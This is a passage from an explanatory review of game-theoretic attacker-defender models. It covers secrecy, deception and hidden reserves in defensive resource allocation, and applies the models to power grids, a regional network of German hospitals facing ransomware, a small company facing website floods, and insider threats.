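Hiding the guard's location also helps when the attacker's type is uncertain. The publicity-seeker attacks the station however likely it is to be guarded. If he and the damage-seeker are equally likely, the defender's expected loss is about 25.5 when she secretly guards the station with probability just over 4/33, compared with 32 when the guard is visible. With a hidden guard, she should always guard the station if the probability of a publicity-seeker is above 2/3, whereas with a visible guard the threshold is 4/7.

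### How weak a site is

The attacker can often see a fence or a guard without knowing how vulnerable the site is. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a defender who knows how vulnerable her sites are and must spend her money before the attacker chooses a target. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if he strikes it, but may also reveal to him that it is weak.

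Suppose two warehouses each hold goods worth 100. A strike on the second succeeds with probability 0.5. A strike on the first succeeds with probability 0.4 if its roof is sound and 0.6 if the roof is rotten. The defender knows the roof's condition, but the attacker knows only that there is a one in four chance it is rotten. He expects to destroy 45 at the first warehouse and 50 at the second, so he strikes the second, and the defender's expected loss is 50. If the roof is in fact rotten, she could move money from the second warehouse to the first until a strike on either succeeds with probability 0.55. But if he infers from the move that the roof is rotten, her expected loss rises to 55, so she does better to leave the roof as it is.

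Powell finds that the need for secrecy generally takes priority when an extra dollar buys no more safety at a weak site than at a sound one. The defender then makes the same allocation whether the site is weak or strong, so the attacker learns nothing from it. A defender with a sound site would like to prove it by visibly spending little there. If money does little good at a weak site, a defender with a weak one loses no more than a defender with a sound one would by spending equally little, so she can do the same, and the attacker cannot tell the two apart.

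The result may reverse if an extra dollar protects a weak site more than a strong one. The first hundred dollars greatly improves the security of a building that lacks only a lock, so its owner would give up a lot of protection by leaving it unlocked to make it look secure. Defenders with weak sites may then spend differently from those with strong sites, even though this reveals which sites are weak.

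Powell's answer is an equilibrium, so the attacker and the defender have to agree on how likely each vulnerability is. Rios and Rios Insua drop that requirement in an example with two sites. The defender has secretly split her resources 50-50 between the sites, and the attacker knows the total but not the split. She can then move some resources from one site to the other while he watches. He then strikes one site with everything he has, and the chance that the strike fails equals that site's share of the resources.

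If the attacker knew the split, the defender would leave it unchanged and an attack would fail half the time. But she believes he probably overrates site 1, and she models his estimate of its share as a beta distribution whose mean could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. She also believes he will learn from her move, so she has to model what he would infer about the split from each possible move. That depends on what he thinks she expects him to do. She stops the regress there with a simple rule: he strikes whichever site he estimates to be weaker after the move, without revising his estimate of the original split.

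A simulation of 5,000 attackers advises her to move 15 percent of her resources from site 1 to site 2. The forecast chance of an attack on site 2 is then 0.94, and the chance that no attack succeeds is

$$0.35 \times 0.06 + 0.65 \times 0.94 \approx 0.63.$$

The move fits what the attacker already believes, because a defender who takes resources away from site 1 seems to have plenty there. If she moves much more than 15 percent, he begins to suspect that site 1 is now the weaker one, and the forecast chance of an attack there climbs steeply. A second, lower peak comes at a move of 15 percent in the opposite direction, where the chance that no attack succeeds is about 0.53. Reinforcing site 1 makes him think it was short of protection, and the chance of an attack on it becomes 0.59.

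After the recommended move, an attack fails with probability 0.65 at site 2 and 0.35 at site 1. The defender therefore does better than with an even split whenever she thinks an attack on site 2 is more likely than not. Her forecast puts that probability at 0.94, which leaves plenty of room for error in the long chain of guesses behind it. The advice is most vulnerable in its assumption that the attacker overrates the defense at site 1. If he has an informant who knows the real split, he attacks site 1, where the attack fails with probability only 0.35.

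### How much she has

Announcing the probability of a guard at each site reveals how many guards there are, because the probabilities add up to that number. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues ask whether the defender should instead put some of her officers in plain clothes. In their model, she can hide a patrol but cannot fake one, so any patrol the attacker sees is real.

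In their example, a police station has one patrol unit or two, with equal probability, and three districts to protect. If the attacker hits an unpatrolled district, he gains 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. He gains nothing from attacking a patrolled district.

- If the police announce their odds, a station with one unit covers A and B half the time each and loses 6. A station with two units covers A and B seven days in eight and C one day in four. The attacker then expects 1.5 from any district, so the police lose 1.5.
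- If a station with two units always hides one, the attacker sees a single unit every day. He expects 6 from A or B against one unit and nothing against two, because two units cover both districts all the time. His average is 3, which is more than the 2 he could get from C, so he keeps attacking A and B. The police lose 6 with one unit and nothing with two.

Hiding the second unit lowers the average loss from 3.75 to 3 because the attacker does not know whether the police are weak or strong. He avoids C because they might be weak, and when they are strong he attacks where he cannot win.

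Guo and colleagues prove that hiding is always at least as good as announcing in a zero-sum game. The result does not carry over to games that aren't zero-sum. If the police also gained 8 from stopping an attacker in district C, a station with two units would do better to announce its odds. The attacker would then be indifferent between the districts, so the police could steer him to C and expect to gain 0.5 instead of breaking even.

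Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and up to eight guards, and varied how close the games were to zero-sum. Secrecy was better for the defender only when the correlation parameter, which is 1 in a zero-sum game, was above about 0.93. They argue that most security problems are close enough to zero-sum for this to explain why agencies use both uniformed and plain-clothes officers. A market bombing may be that close to zero-sum, but problems in which the defender pays for recovery are less so. The repair bill at the station, for example, is a loss to her and no gain to the attacker, which is why she wants to steer him to the depot.

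A well-protected defender can also gain by revealing her strength, depending on what the attacker wants. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, find that owners of well-protected computer systems can deter intruders by signalling how well protected they are, since attackers who want money tend to choose easier systems. But Bier points to hackers who take pride in breaking into the Department of Defense, and to terrorists who get more publicity from striking the Pentagon than a soft target. Advertising a strong defence to such attackers may invite an attack.

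### Truth, silence and lies over several periods

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly has to consider what the attacker will learn later. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models the one-period problem, in which the defender can disclose her allocation truthfully, say nothing, or lie. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends the problem to several periods. It starts from the earlier finding that a defender with no private information should tell the truth whenever that is the cheapest option, and examines what changes when the attacker does not know which of two types of defender he faces.

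In each period the defender buys either police patrols, which last only for that period, or capital such as barriers, which keeps half its effect in the next period. She then announces "patrols" or "capital", or stays silent. In most of the examples, patrols give an effective defence $e$ of 2 and new capital gives 1, and an attack succeeds with probability $1/(1+e)$. The target is worth 20 to both sides, silence costs the defender 1, and a lie costs her 2. The attacker pays a fixed cost each time he attacks.

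A defender can gain by lying when her costs are private. In one example, patrols are cheap for nine defenders in ten. For the tenth, patrols cost 4, perhaps because her voters dislike them, while capital costs nothing. At the start of each period, the attacker learns what the defender bought in the previous one. Over two periods, the results depend on the attacker's cost of attacking.

| Cost of an attack | What the attacker does | What the defender with costly patrols does |
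|---|---|---|
| 4 | Attacks in both periods | Buys capital and says so |
| 6 | Attacks in the first period only | Buys capital, and claims patrols in the second period |
| 8 | Never attacks | Buys capital, and claims patrols in the first period |
| 10 | Never attacks | Buys capital and says so |

An attack costs the attacker 8. It would bring him 10 on average against a target defended by capital alone, and 6.7 against one defended by patrols. When the defender announces patrols, she is telling the truth nine times in ten, so he expects to gain about 7 and does not attack. He discovers the lie before the second period, but by then she has had time to build a real defence. The capital left over from the first period reduces his expected gain to 8, which only equals his cost.

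When attacks are cheap, the attacker attacks whatever the defender says, and when they are expensive, he stays away regardless, so she has a reason to mislead him only when the cost is in between. If he never learns what defenses she bought and does not see how earlier attacks turned out, she can lie in both periods, as Zhuang and colleagues found at an attack cost of 9.

They also report that a defender can use silence as a signal. When only the defender knows how effective her patrols are, a strong defender stays silent in the first period to set herself apart from a weak one, and the attacker does not attack her in the second. The same happens when only the defender knows the target's value, with the defender of the less valuable target staying silent.

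This result looks fragile. At an attack cost of 4, a weak defender who also stayed silent would lose 1, but the attacker would take her for a strong one and not attack her in the second period, saving her a discounted loss of 6. Weak defenders would therefore copy strong ones, and the attacker could no longer infer a defender's type from her silence. The solution method appears not to account for this because it recalculates the attacker's later beliefs whenever a defender changes her plan, even though he cannot see the change. The lies at attack costs of 6 and 8 do not have this problem, since there the deceiver is already the one copying.

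Zhuang and colleagues say that equilibria with secrecy or deception were rare and hard to obtain in their model, although both are common in practice. They suspect this is because the model assumes common knowledge and full rationality. The defender has more reason to keep secrets when the attacker can be fooled more than an equilibrium allows, like the one who overrates site 1.

### A hidden reserve

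With a second defence, the defender can also show or hide her ability to respond. If the attacker does not know about the repair crew in the station and depot example, he thinks a successful strike on the station is worth 100 instead of 30. The table gives the defender's expected loss when she announces the best odds for her guard and the attacker believes them.

| Repair crew | Chance that the guard is at the station | Loss if attacking is free | Loss if attacking costs him 30 |
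|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/27 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Exists, and he does not know | Just under 16/27 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Exists, and he knows | Just over 4/33 | 21.8 | 0 |

If an attack costs the attacker 30, the defender should show him the crew, because he would then gain at most about 22 from either site and would not attack. A hidden crew would not deter him, since he would plan his attack as if it did not exist, but it would still cut her loss from 44.4 to 17.8 once he attacked.

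If attacking is free, nothing will deter the attacker, and the defender does slightly better by hiding her crew than by showing it. He attacks the station, which is the site she can rebuild, and she can keep the guard there more than half the time. The station becomes a decoy, like the "honey pot" Bier describes in computer security, a machine that looks as if it holds valuable data but does not. The announced odds do not reveal the crew, since a defender without one would announce almost exactly the same odds.

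A defender who wants to reveal her crew has to do more than announce it, because a defender without one would gain from making the same claim. When an attack costs 30, being believed would cut her loss from 44.4 to zero. The attacker should therefore ignore a bare announcement and look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a rehearsal or a yard full of spare parts. He can also learn from such evidence what to sabotage first.

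A defender can also advertise retaliation. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can signal her capacity to strike back but cannot be sure who attacked her. In some equilibria her signal deters the attacker, even though he cannot verify it and she deliberately makes it noisy.

A hidden reserve also loses its value with use. Once the defender has rebuilt the station in a few days, the attacker knows about the crew. If he attacks again, the best she can do is 21.8, which she could have had by showing him the crew at the start.

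## What have these models found for power grids, hospitals and computer networks?

The tuna boat's owner had four first defences and three responses to choose from. Someone protecting a power grid or a group of hospitals has far more options, and researchers keep the largest models solvable by assuming that the attacker has no private information.

### Oil, a border and a test grid

In 2006, Brown and colleagues analyzed part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US-Mexico border near Yuma in Arizona, and an electrical transmission grid. Only the grid case has all three moves.

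The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve keeps 700 million barrels of crude oil in underground caverns, about two months' supply for the country. The case covers its Louisiana section, where two storage sites feed pipelines that end at four refineries, four ports and 14 export pipelines. In the model, an attacker destroys parts of this network, and the operator then sends as much oil as possible through the rest. The analysts compared three options for the first defence by hand rather than searching for the best one.

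- With no protection, an attacker who destroys the two storage sites stops all the oil.
- If the defender protects a "backbone" that links the sites to the rest of the network, he must destroy at least seven other components to cut the maximum output below half.
- If she secures everything within ten miles of each site, three quarters of the capacity survives any number of attacks he could plausibly make.

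Brown and colleagues estimated the pipeline capacities from public sources. They give no costs for the options, so the case shows what each would protect but not which is worth buying.

The Yuma case has two moves. The defender places patrols, checkpoints and sensors, and then one infiltrator picks a route through the area's roads, footpaths and legal crossings. His chance of getting through unseen is the product of his chances on each stretch, so two stretches at 0.9 and 0.8 give him 0.72. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding his safest route is the same problem as finding the shortest route between two towns, which a computer can solve quickly.

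| Defences | Chance of detecting him |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.04 |
| One checkpoint, one remote observation post, two road patrols, sensors on up to 15 road segments and a helicopter, all visible | 0.07 |
| The same, with a second checkpoint | 0.11 |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | 0.6 |

The last figure is so high because the infiltrator still takes the route through downtown Yuma that was safest before it had roadblocks. Brown and colleagues warn that infiltrators would eventually catch on, and that only the relative sizes of these numbers mean much. Secrecy usually helps less once the infiltrator expects a roadblock somewhere. In the station and depot example, hiding the guard from an attacker who knew the defender might do so cut her loss only from 32 to 26.7.

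The grid example uses a test system from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers with 48 junctions and 69 power lines. The defender hardens eight lines, the attacker cuts four, and the operator reroutes the current to minimize unmet demand. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs \$1,000.

| Lines the defender hardens | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | \$915,023 |
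| The four lines in that attack, plus the best four others | \$538,192 |
| The best eight | \$421,028 |

The best plan hardens only two of the four lines cut in the worst attack on the unprotected grid. Those lines do great damage because they fail together, so hardening two of them disrupts the attack. The attacker then cuts four different lines. A planner who hardened all four of the original lines would pay 28 percent more in the worst case. At the time, the team could find the worst attacks on full-sized grids but could not solve the three-move problem for them.

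By 2006 the group had about 70 red-team studies, in which officer-students played the attacker against a realistic system. Some teams could do more damage than the group had predicted and others less, and a check of single failures sometimes missed the best targets. Road networks were very robust and fuel pipelines very fragile. Supply chains were also fragile, because companies had trimmed them until only one path joined any two places, so any cut split the network. Adding a few alternative routes or moving spare capacity elsewhere fixed this, and was cheap compared with most hardening.

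Brown and colleagues report that two models from this work had gone into military planning systems, one for placing missile defences and the other for choosing ways to delay a nuclear weapons programme. They describe no decision about the oil reserve, the border or a real grid that followed from the three cases.

### Grids that depend on computers

A trilevel model gives the best defence for one grid, one level of demand and one budget for each side. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025), in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, object that an analyst must run the whole model again whenever any of these changes. In their grids, the defender protects some lines and generators. The attacker then cuts lines physically or disconnects generators through their control links, and the operator adjusts the rest of the grid so that as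 few customers as possible lose power.

In their method, the analyst does the slow part, ranking the attacks, only once. She finds the worst attack on the unprotected grid, forbids that exact attack, searches again, and repeats this until she has a long list in order of damage. She then looks for the set of components whose protection blocks the longest unbroken run of attacks from the top of the list. Protecting any one component of an attack blocks it. The order of the list never changes, because protecting a component rules out some attacks without changing the damage the others would do.

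Suppose, as an invented illustration, that the list has four attacks, each on two of the components A to E.

| Attack | Lost power | If she protects A | If she protects B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | Blocked | Blocked |
| A and C | 90 | Blocked | Blocked |
| B and D | 80 | Possible | Blocked |
| C and E | 70 | Possible | Blocked |

If she can protect only one component, she should choose A, which leaves a worst attack of 80, compared with 90 for B and 100 for C. If she can protect two, she should choose B and C, which together block every attack on the list. Any pair that includes A leaves an attack of at least 70. The best pair therefore excludes A, even though A is the best single choice. Tönges and colleagues found the same effect in a standard grid with 30 junctions.

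The tests used benchmark grids with 9 to 120 junctions, with 216 to 526 attacks listed for each version and one to five components protected. Choosing the components took about a second on a laptop. The method could also merge the attack lists for an hour of high demand and an hour of low demand, and choose one set of components to protect in both cases. In grids that draw power from a larger outside network, the transformers mattered most, and protecting a single component cut the worst loss by about half. The other test grids needed more components protected. In the smallest, protecting two cut the worst loss by about 40 percent.

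Building the list of attacks takes time, so Tönges and colleagues accept that an ordinary trilevel model is more efficient when there are only a few cases to solve. The list also has to be long enough that the chosen components cannot block every attack on it, because otherwise the analyst does not know how bad the next attack would be.

The attacker in this study knows the grid perfectly and wants to cut off as much power as possible. He may hide how many components he can hit, and the method helps with this because the analyst can put attacks of several sizes on the list. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) also assumes an "omniscient adversary", who uses electric-car chargers to disturb the grid as much as he can. The defender divides the networks that control the chargers into separate segments.

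### Sixty-two German hospitals

The most detailed of the recent three-move models is about hospitals. In 2020, criminals attacked six American hospitals with the ransomware Ryuk, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Helfrich and Grass (2026), in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks*, ask how a ministry, task force or hospital association should prepare a region for attacks on several hospitals at once.

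Before the attack, the defender divides her budget among cooperation agreements, backup capacity and IT controls. Under a cooperation agreement, one hospital treats a set volume of another's patients. Backup capacity includes old but working equipment in storage and temporary staff on call. IT controls include firewalls, regular software updates and staff training.

The attacker then moves through an attack graph, a map of everything an intruder could do. Each point on the map is a level of access, such as full control of one workstation, and each arrow is an action that takes him from one point to another, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Every action $e$ needs some effort $s_e$, and each control $c$ that the defender has bought adds $s_{e,c}$ to it. If $a_e$ is 1 for the actions he takes and $d_c$ is 1 for the controls she has bought, his attack must satisfy

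$$\sum_e \Big( s_e + \sum_c s_{e,c}\, d_c \Big)\, a_e \;\le\; B,$$

where $B$ is his budget. With a budget of 10, for example, he can take five actions that need an effort of 2 each, but only three if controls raise each to 3. An attack can branch towards several hospitals, and he pays only once for any action that the branches share. Breaking into a system that serves several hospitals is therefore good value for him.

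Each system the attacker reaches reduces a hospital's capacity for 14 days. If he disables the patient records, for instance, staff have to write on paper and the hospital works at 90 percent of capacity. The defender responds by rescheduling treatment over four months. She can use only the agreements and backup capacity she arranged beforehand, and transfers between hospitals take time. The model counts how many procedures are behind schedule each day and how many miss the period in which they should take place.

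The case covers 62 public hospitals in the state of Baden-Württemberg, under 38 operators, with 58 types of procedure. The attack graph has 20,611 points and 144,158 actions. The figures for staff, equipment and treatment come from the hospitals' own quality reports for 2023, but Helfrich and Grass generated artificial computer networks from typical configurations and known weaknesses. They set the budgets to cover about 20 percent of the defender's possible measures and about 5 percent of the attacker's possible actions. The solution took five days to compute.

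The defender spends 71.7 percent of her budget on cooperation agreements, 27.4 percent on backup capacity and 0.9 percent on IT controls. The worst attack then cuts capacity by up to 20 percent a day for two weeks. Hospitals use the backup capacity in those two weeks and the agreements over about two months. At the worst point, 32,243 procedures are behind schedule, about 17 percent of those planned by then, and the backlog takes 76 days to clear. Over the whole period, 520 procedures miss their time window. Helfrich and Grass report this as 0.32 percent of all procedures, but their figures for delay imply a total of about 1.65 million, which would make it 0.03 percent.

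They conclude that strengthening IT evenly across the region pushes the attacker away from rural hospitals and towards the cities. The defender prefers this because city hospitals have more backup capacity and can quickly send patients to one another. Similarly, in Bier's model, protecting one site moves the attacker to another. However, the evidence for a shift is weak. The published map shows where the worst attack falls after the defender has spent her budget, but there is no map of an unprepared region to compare it with. The big hospitals are in the cities, so an attacker who wanted to delay as many operations as possible might have gone there anyway.

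Helfrich and Grass solved a smaller case with four hospitals to see what each measure contributes. The table gives the total harm as a share of the harm with no preparation.

| Preparation | Harm remaining |
|---|---|
| Cooperation only | 93% |
| IT controls only | 86% |
| Cooperation and IT controls | 54% |
| Backup capacity only | 39% |
| Backup capacity and IT controls | 38% |
| Cooperation and backup capacity | 37% |
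| All three | 15% |

Once a region has backup capacity, adding either of the other measures alone barely helps, but adding both cuts the harm by more than half. One likely reason is that an agreement is useful only if the partner hospital is still working, and IT controls limit how many hospitals the attacker can disable. So controls can be important even though they get only a tiny share of the budget in the large case. The paper does not report what each combination costs, so the table can't show which gives the best value for money.

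The plan also depends on how the model adds up harm. Total delay has a weight of 1, while recovery time and the worst single day each have a weight of 0.01. In the large case, total delay is 859,496 and the 76 days of recovery add only 0.76, so the defender is in effect minimising only total delay. In the four-hospital case, the budget was split in the same pattern when Helfrich and Grass changed these weights. Raising the defender's budget by 10 percent cut total delay by up to 27 percent, while changing the attacker's budget altered overall harm by up to 10 percent. The second result is mildly reassuring for a defender who has to guess the attacker's budget, but the tests let the attacker take only 0.5 to 2 percent of the possible actions, compared with 5 percent in the large case.

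Helfrich and Grass state that both sides know everything about each other's decisions and their consequences, and that the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. This fits a hostile state trying to cause chaos better than it fits a criminal gang. Gangs want money, so they would look for hospitals likely to pay, which need not be the ones where a shutdown delays the most operations. The worst-case ceiling also holds for gangs if the attack budget is high enough, but a defender who expected a gang might spend the money elsewhere. The study tests a method on partly real data and does not report that any authority has used the plan.

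### A small company and its rival

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) allows for hidden aims, and uses the method from the tuna boat example to help a company protect its computers. In the three-move version, the company splits its security measures into a preventive set, which the attacker can see, and a reactive set, which it uses once it knows what has happened. It chooses the two sets that together give the highest expected utility against the simulated attackers. The sets may share a budget, so money spent on prevention may not be available for the response.

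The framework also assigns probabilities to accidents such as fires, so a company can compare the benefits of a sprinkler and a firewall, which is hard to do with a worst-case model.

The worked case has only the first two moves. Rios Insua and colleagues based it on a real Spanish company with 60 employees and 90 computers, but simplified the case and disguised the data. The company faces fire, computer viruses and a competitor who may flood its website with traffic to steal its customers. It can buy a fire-protection system, a firewall, better procedures, one of four sizes of protection against traffic floods, and one of three kinds of insurance. Because it can also decline any of these, it has 160 possible plans. Some inputs come from records, such as 147 fires in industrial buildings in Vitoria over five years, and others from expert judgement.

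The competitor can try to flood the site up to 30 times. The forecasts in the table come from the company's simulation of 20,000 competitors with different estimates of the odds and different appetites for risk. The last two columns are based on the company's own estimates, under which a successful attempt costs it about €40,600 in lost business.

| Protection (gigabits per second) | Price | Average number of attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss of business |
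|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 | 1 | €1.1 million |
| 2 | €2,400 | 28 | 0.95 | €1.1 million |
| 5 | €3,600 | 27 | 0.44 | €480,000 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 21 | 0.03 | €25,000 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan combines the largest protection with a firewall, a fire-protection system and the most comprehensive insurance, for about €16,000. If the company can spend only €8,000, it should buy the firewall, the 10-gigabit protection and the same insurance, for €7,650. The fire-protection system stays in the best plan unless the yearly chance of a fire, about 2 percent, falls below 1 percent.

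The case for the largest protection depends on the assumption that the competitor seeks risk. Against the 10-gigabit protection, an attempt earns him about €1,200 on average. It costs him €792 and carries a 0.2 percent chance of detection, which would cost him about €2.4 million, or an average of €4,900 per attempt. A competitor who cared about average profit would therefore stay away, and the 10-gigabit protection would be enough. The simulated competitors attack because their utility rises with the eighth to tenth power of their gain, which makes them about as risk-seeking as the simulated pirates. The larger protection costs only €7,200 more, however, so if the competitor must be one of these two kinds, it is worth buying when the chance that he is the risk-seeking kind is above about 28 percent.

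Rios Insua and colleagues also built a smaller example to compare their method with ordinary game theory. A defender has to connect two data centres. She can use a shared campus network, either unencrypted for free or encrypted for 25,000, or she can pay 100,000 for a private line that an attacker on campus cannot reach. If his aims and beliefs are common knowledge, she knows he would not attack the encrypted network, so she chooses encryption. If she is unsure of them, her simulation gives an 18 percent chance that he attacks the encrypted network, and she pays for the private line.

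From their figures, the defender would choose the line whenever she thought the chance of attack was above about 3 percent, because she is extremely averse to risk. The encrypted network would cost her only about 41,000 on average, even with an 18 percent chance of attack. The example shows that dropping common knowledge can change the decision, but a defender who cared mainly about average costs would choose encryption under both methods.

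### An employee who attacks from inside

In *Insider threat modeling*, Joshi, Rios and Rios Insua model all three moves, using invented numbers. An organisation first chooses software that detects unusual activity, security training or random audits. A hostile employee sees this choice and makes a small, medium or large attack, which succeeds or fails. The organisation, which may or may not have identified the employee, then makes a major upgrade to its defences, a minor one or none.

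Joshi and his co-authors forecast the attack first by stating the probabilities directly, as an expert might, and then by simulating the insider's decision to derive them. Each forecast below gives the chances of a small, a medium and a large attack, in that order.

| First defence | Direct forecast | Expected utility | Simulated forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −9.9 | 0.07, 0.09, 0.84 | 8.8 |
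| Training | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | −7.6 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.31 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | −56.8 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | −48.2 |

The direct forecast favours training, but the simulated forecast favours the software because it predicts that the software will provoke large attacks. The organisation would rather face large attacks because it expects them to fail more often.

This prediction comes from a strange feature of the inputs. The simulated insider gains almost 100 whenever the organisation leaves its defences as they are, whether or not his attack worked. He also thinks it will almost always upgrade after a large attack that succeeds but usually do nothing after one that fails. If the organisation identifies him after a large attack, he expects a payoff of about 82 if the attack failed and −51 if it succeeded. He would rather fail, so he chooses the large attack, which is the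 most likely to fail when the software is in place. An analyst who splits a forecast into parts still has to check that the parts together describe plausible behaviour.

The third move adds little in this example. A minor upgrade is always the best response because its value does not depend on what happened earlier. Joshi and his co-authors acknowledge that a real organisation's response would depend on what had happened.

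Their second model adds the organisation's culture, meaning whether staff follow procedures and report suspicious behaviour. Software and audits can make employees feel distrusted, while training is more likely to create a culture in which colleagues stop an attack before it starts. This model favours training under both forecasts. However, the published figures for the simulated forecast do not follow from the paper's inputs. The paper gives 14.4 for training and −7.2 for the software, but recalculating gives −1.3 and −8.2. Joshi and his co-authors then combine the two models, giving the first a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.7, and recommend training. With the corrected figures, the software comes out slightly ahead, at −3.1 against −4.1 for training.

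### Why the large models leave out hidden information

| Case | Moves | Size | What the attacker hides | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test grid, 2006 | 3 | 69 lines, of which the defender hardens 8 | Nothing | Standard test system |
| Benchmark grids, 2025 | 3 | Up to 120 junctions and 154 lines | Nothing | Standard test systems |
| Hospitals, 2026 | 3 | 62 hospitals, 144,158 possible actions | Nothing | Real services, artificial computer networks |
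| Company, 2019 | 2 | 160 plans, up to 30 attempts | Aims and beliefs | Disguised data from a real company |
| Insider, 2019 | 3 | 3 first defences, 3 attacks, 3 responses | Aims and beliefs | Invented |

The cases in earlier sections fit the same pattern. The attacker in the rail network case is fully informed. The pirates and Huang and Zhu's intruder have private information, but each faces a defender with only a few options.

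Part of the reason is computing time. *Robust Network Enhancement* (2026) explains that uncertainty adds another layer of optimisation to a problem that already has several nested layers. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), which studies where to place decoy computers when there are several possible types of attacker, lists scaling up to large networks as a remaining challenge.

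Hidden aims also undermine the main shortcut for solving large cases, the growing list of attacks. Its lower bound relies on the attacker always wanting to do the most harm he can, but an attacker with other aims may pass up a very harmful attack. With the guard at the station, the defender would lose 64 from a strike on the depot, but the publicity-seeker strikes the station and she loses only 8.

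A model can include hidden capabilities without losing the shortcut. In *Electric power system security* (2025), a planner faces several alternative attackers, each with his own set $S_i$ of possible attacks. Each picks the attack in his set that raises the cost of running the grid the most. The planner chooses protection and reserve power to minimise the cost of the reserves plus the expected harm. In the notation of the worst-case model, with $\pi_i$ as the probability of attacker $i$, the expected harm from a defence $w$ is

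$$\sum_i \pi_i \max_{x \in S_i(w)} L(w,x).$$

The algorithm keeps a separate list of attacks for each attacker, and the lower bound remains valid because each one still aims to do as much harm as possible. The paper cites earlier grid work that similarly treated the attacker's resources as uncertain.

In the station and depot example, suppose the attacker can make two strikes with probability $z$ and otherwise only one. A second guard would let the defender cover both sites, saving her 16 against one strike and 24 against two, so he is worth $16 + 8z$ on average. If he costs 20, she should hire him only when $z$ is above one half. A worst-case planner would ignore $z$, never hiring him if she assumed one strike and always hiring him if she assumed two.

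Other researchers have focused on what each side knows. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), an intruder scouts a computer network before advancing. The intruder may learn exactly what the defender has protected, learn nothing, or form a belief that the defender has to guess. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) reviews studies in which one side blocks routes through a network and the other looks for a way through. Either side may not know the true costs of the routes. The defender may also lack information in the third move. *Robust Network Enhancement* describes work by Azizi and Seifi in which the defender sees which links the attacker has hit but not how badly they are damaged.

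An attacker's hidden aims are harder to add to a large model, but a list of attacks like that of Tönges and colleagues might help. The list already gives the damage from each attack. An analyst could also rank the attacks by what each type of attacker, such as a ransom gang or a publicity-seeker, would gain from them, then look up each type's best remaining attack for any set of protected components. The list would have to include attacks that do little damage but appeal to one type, and a search that starts with the most damaging attacks would find those last.
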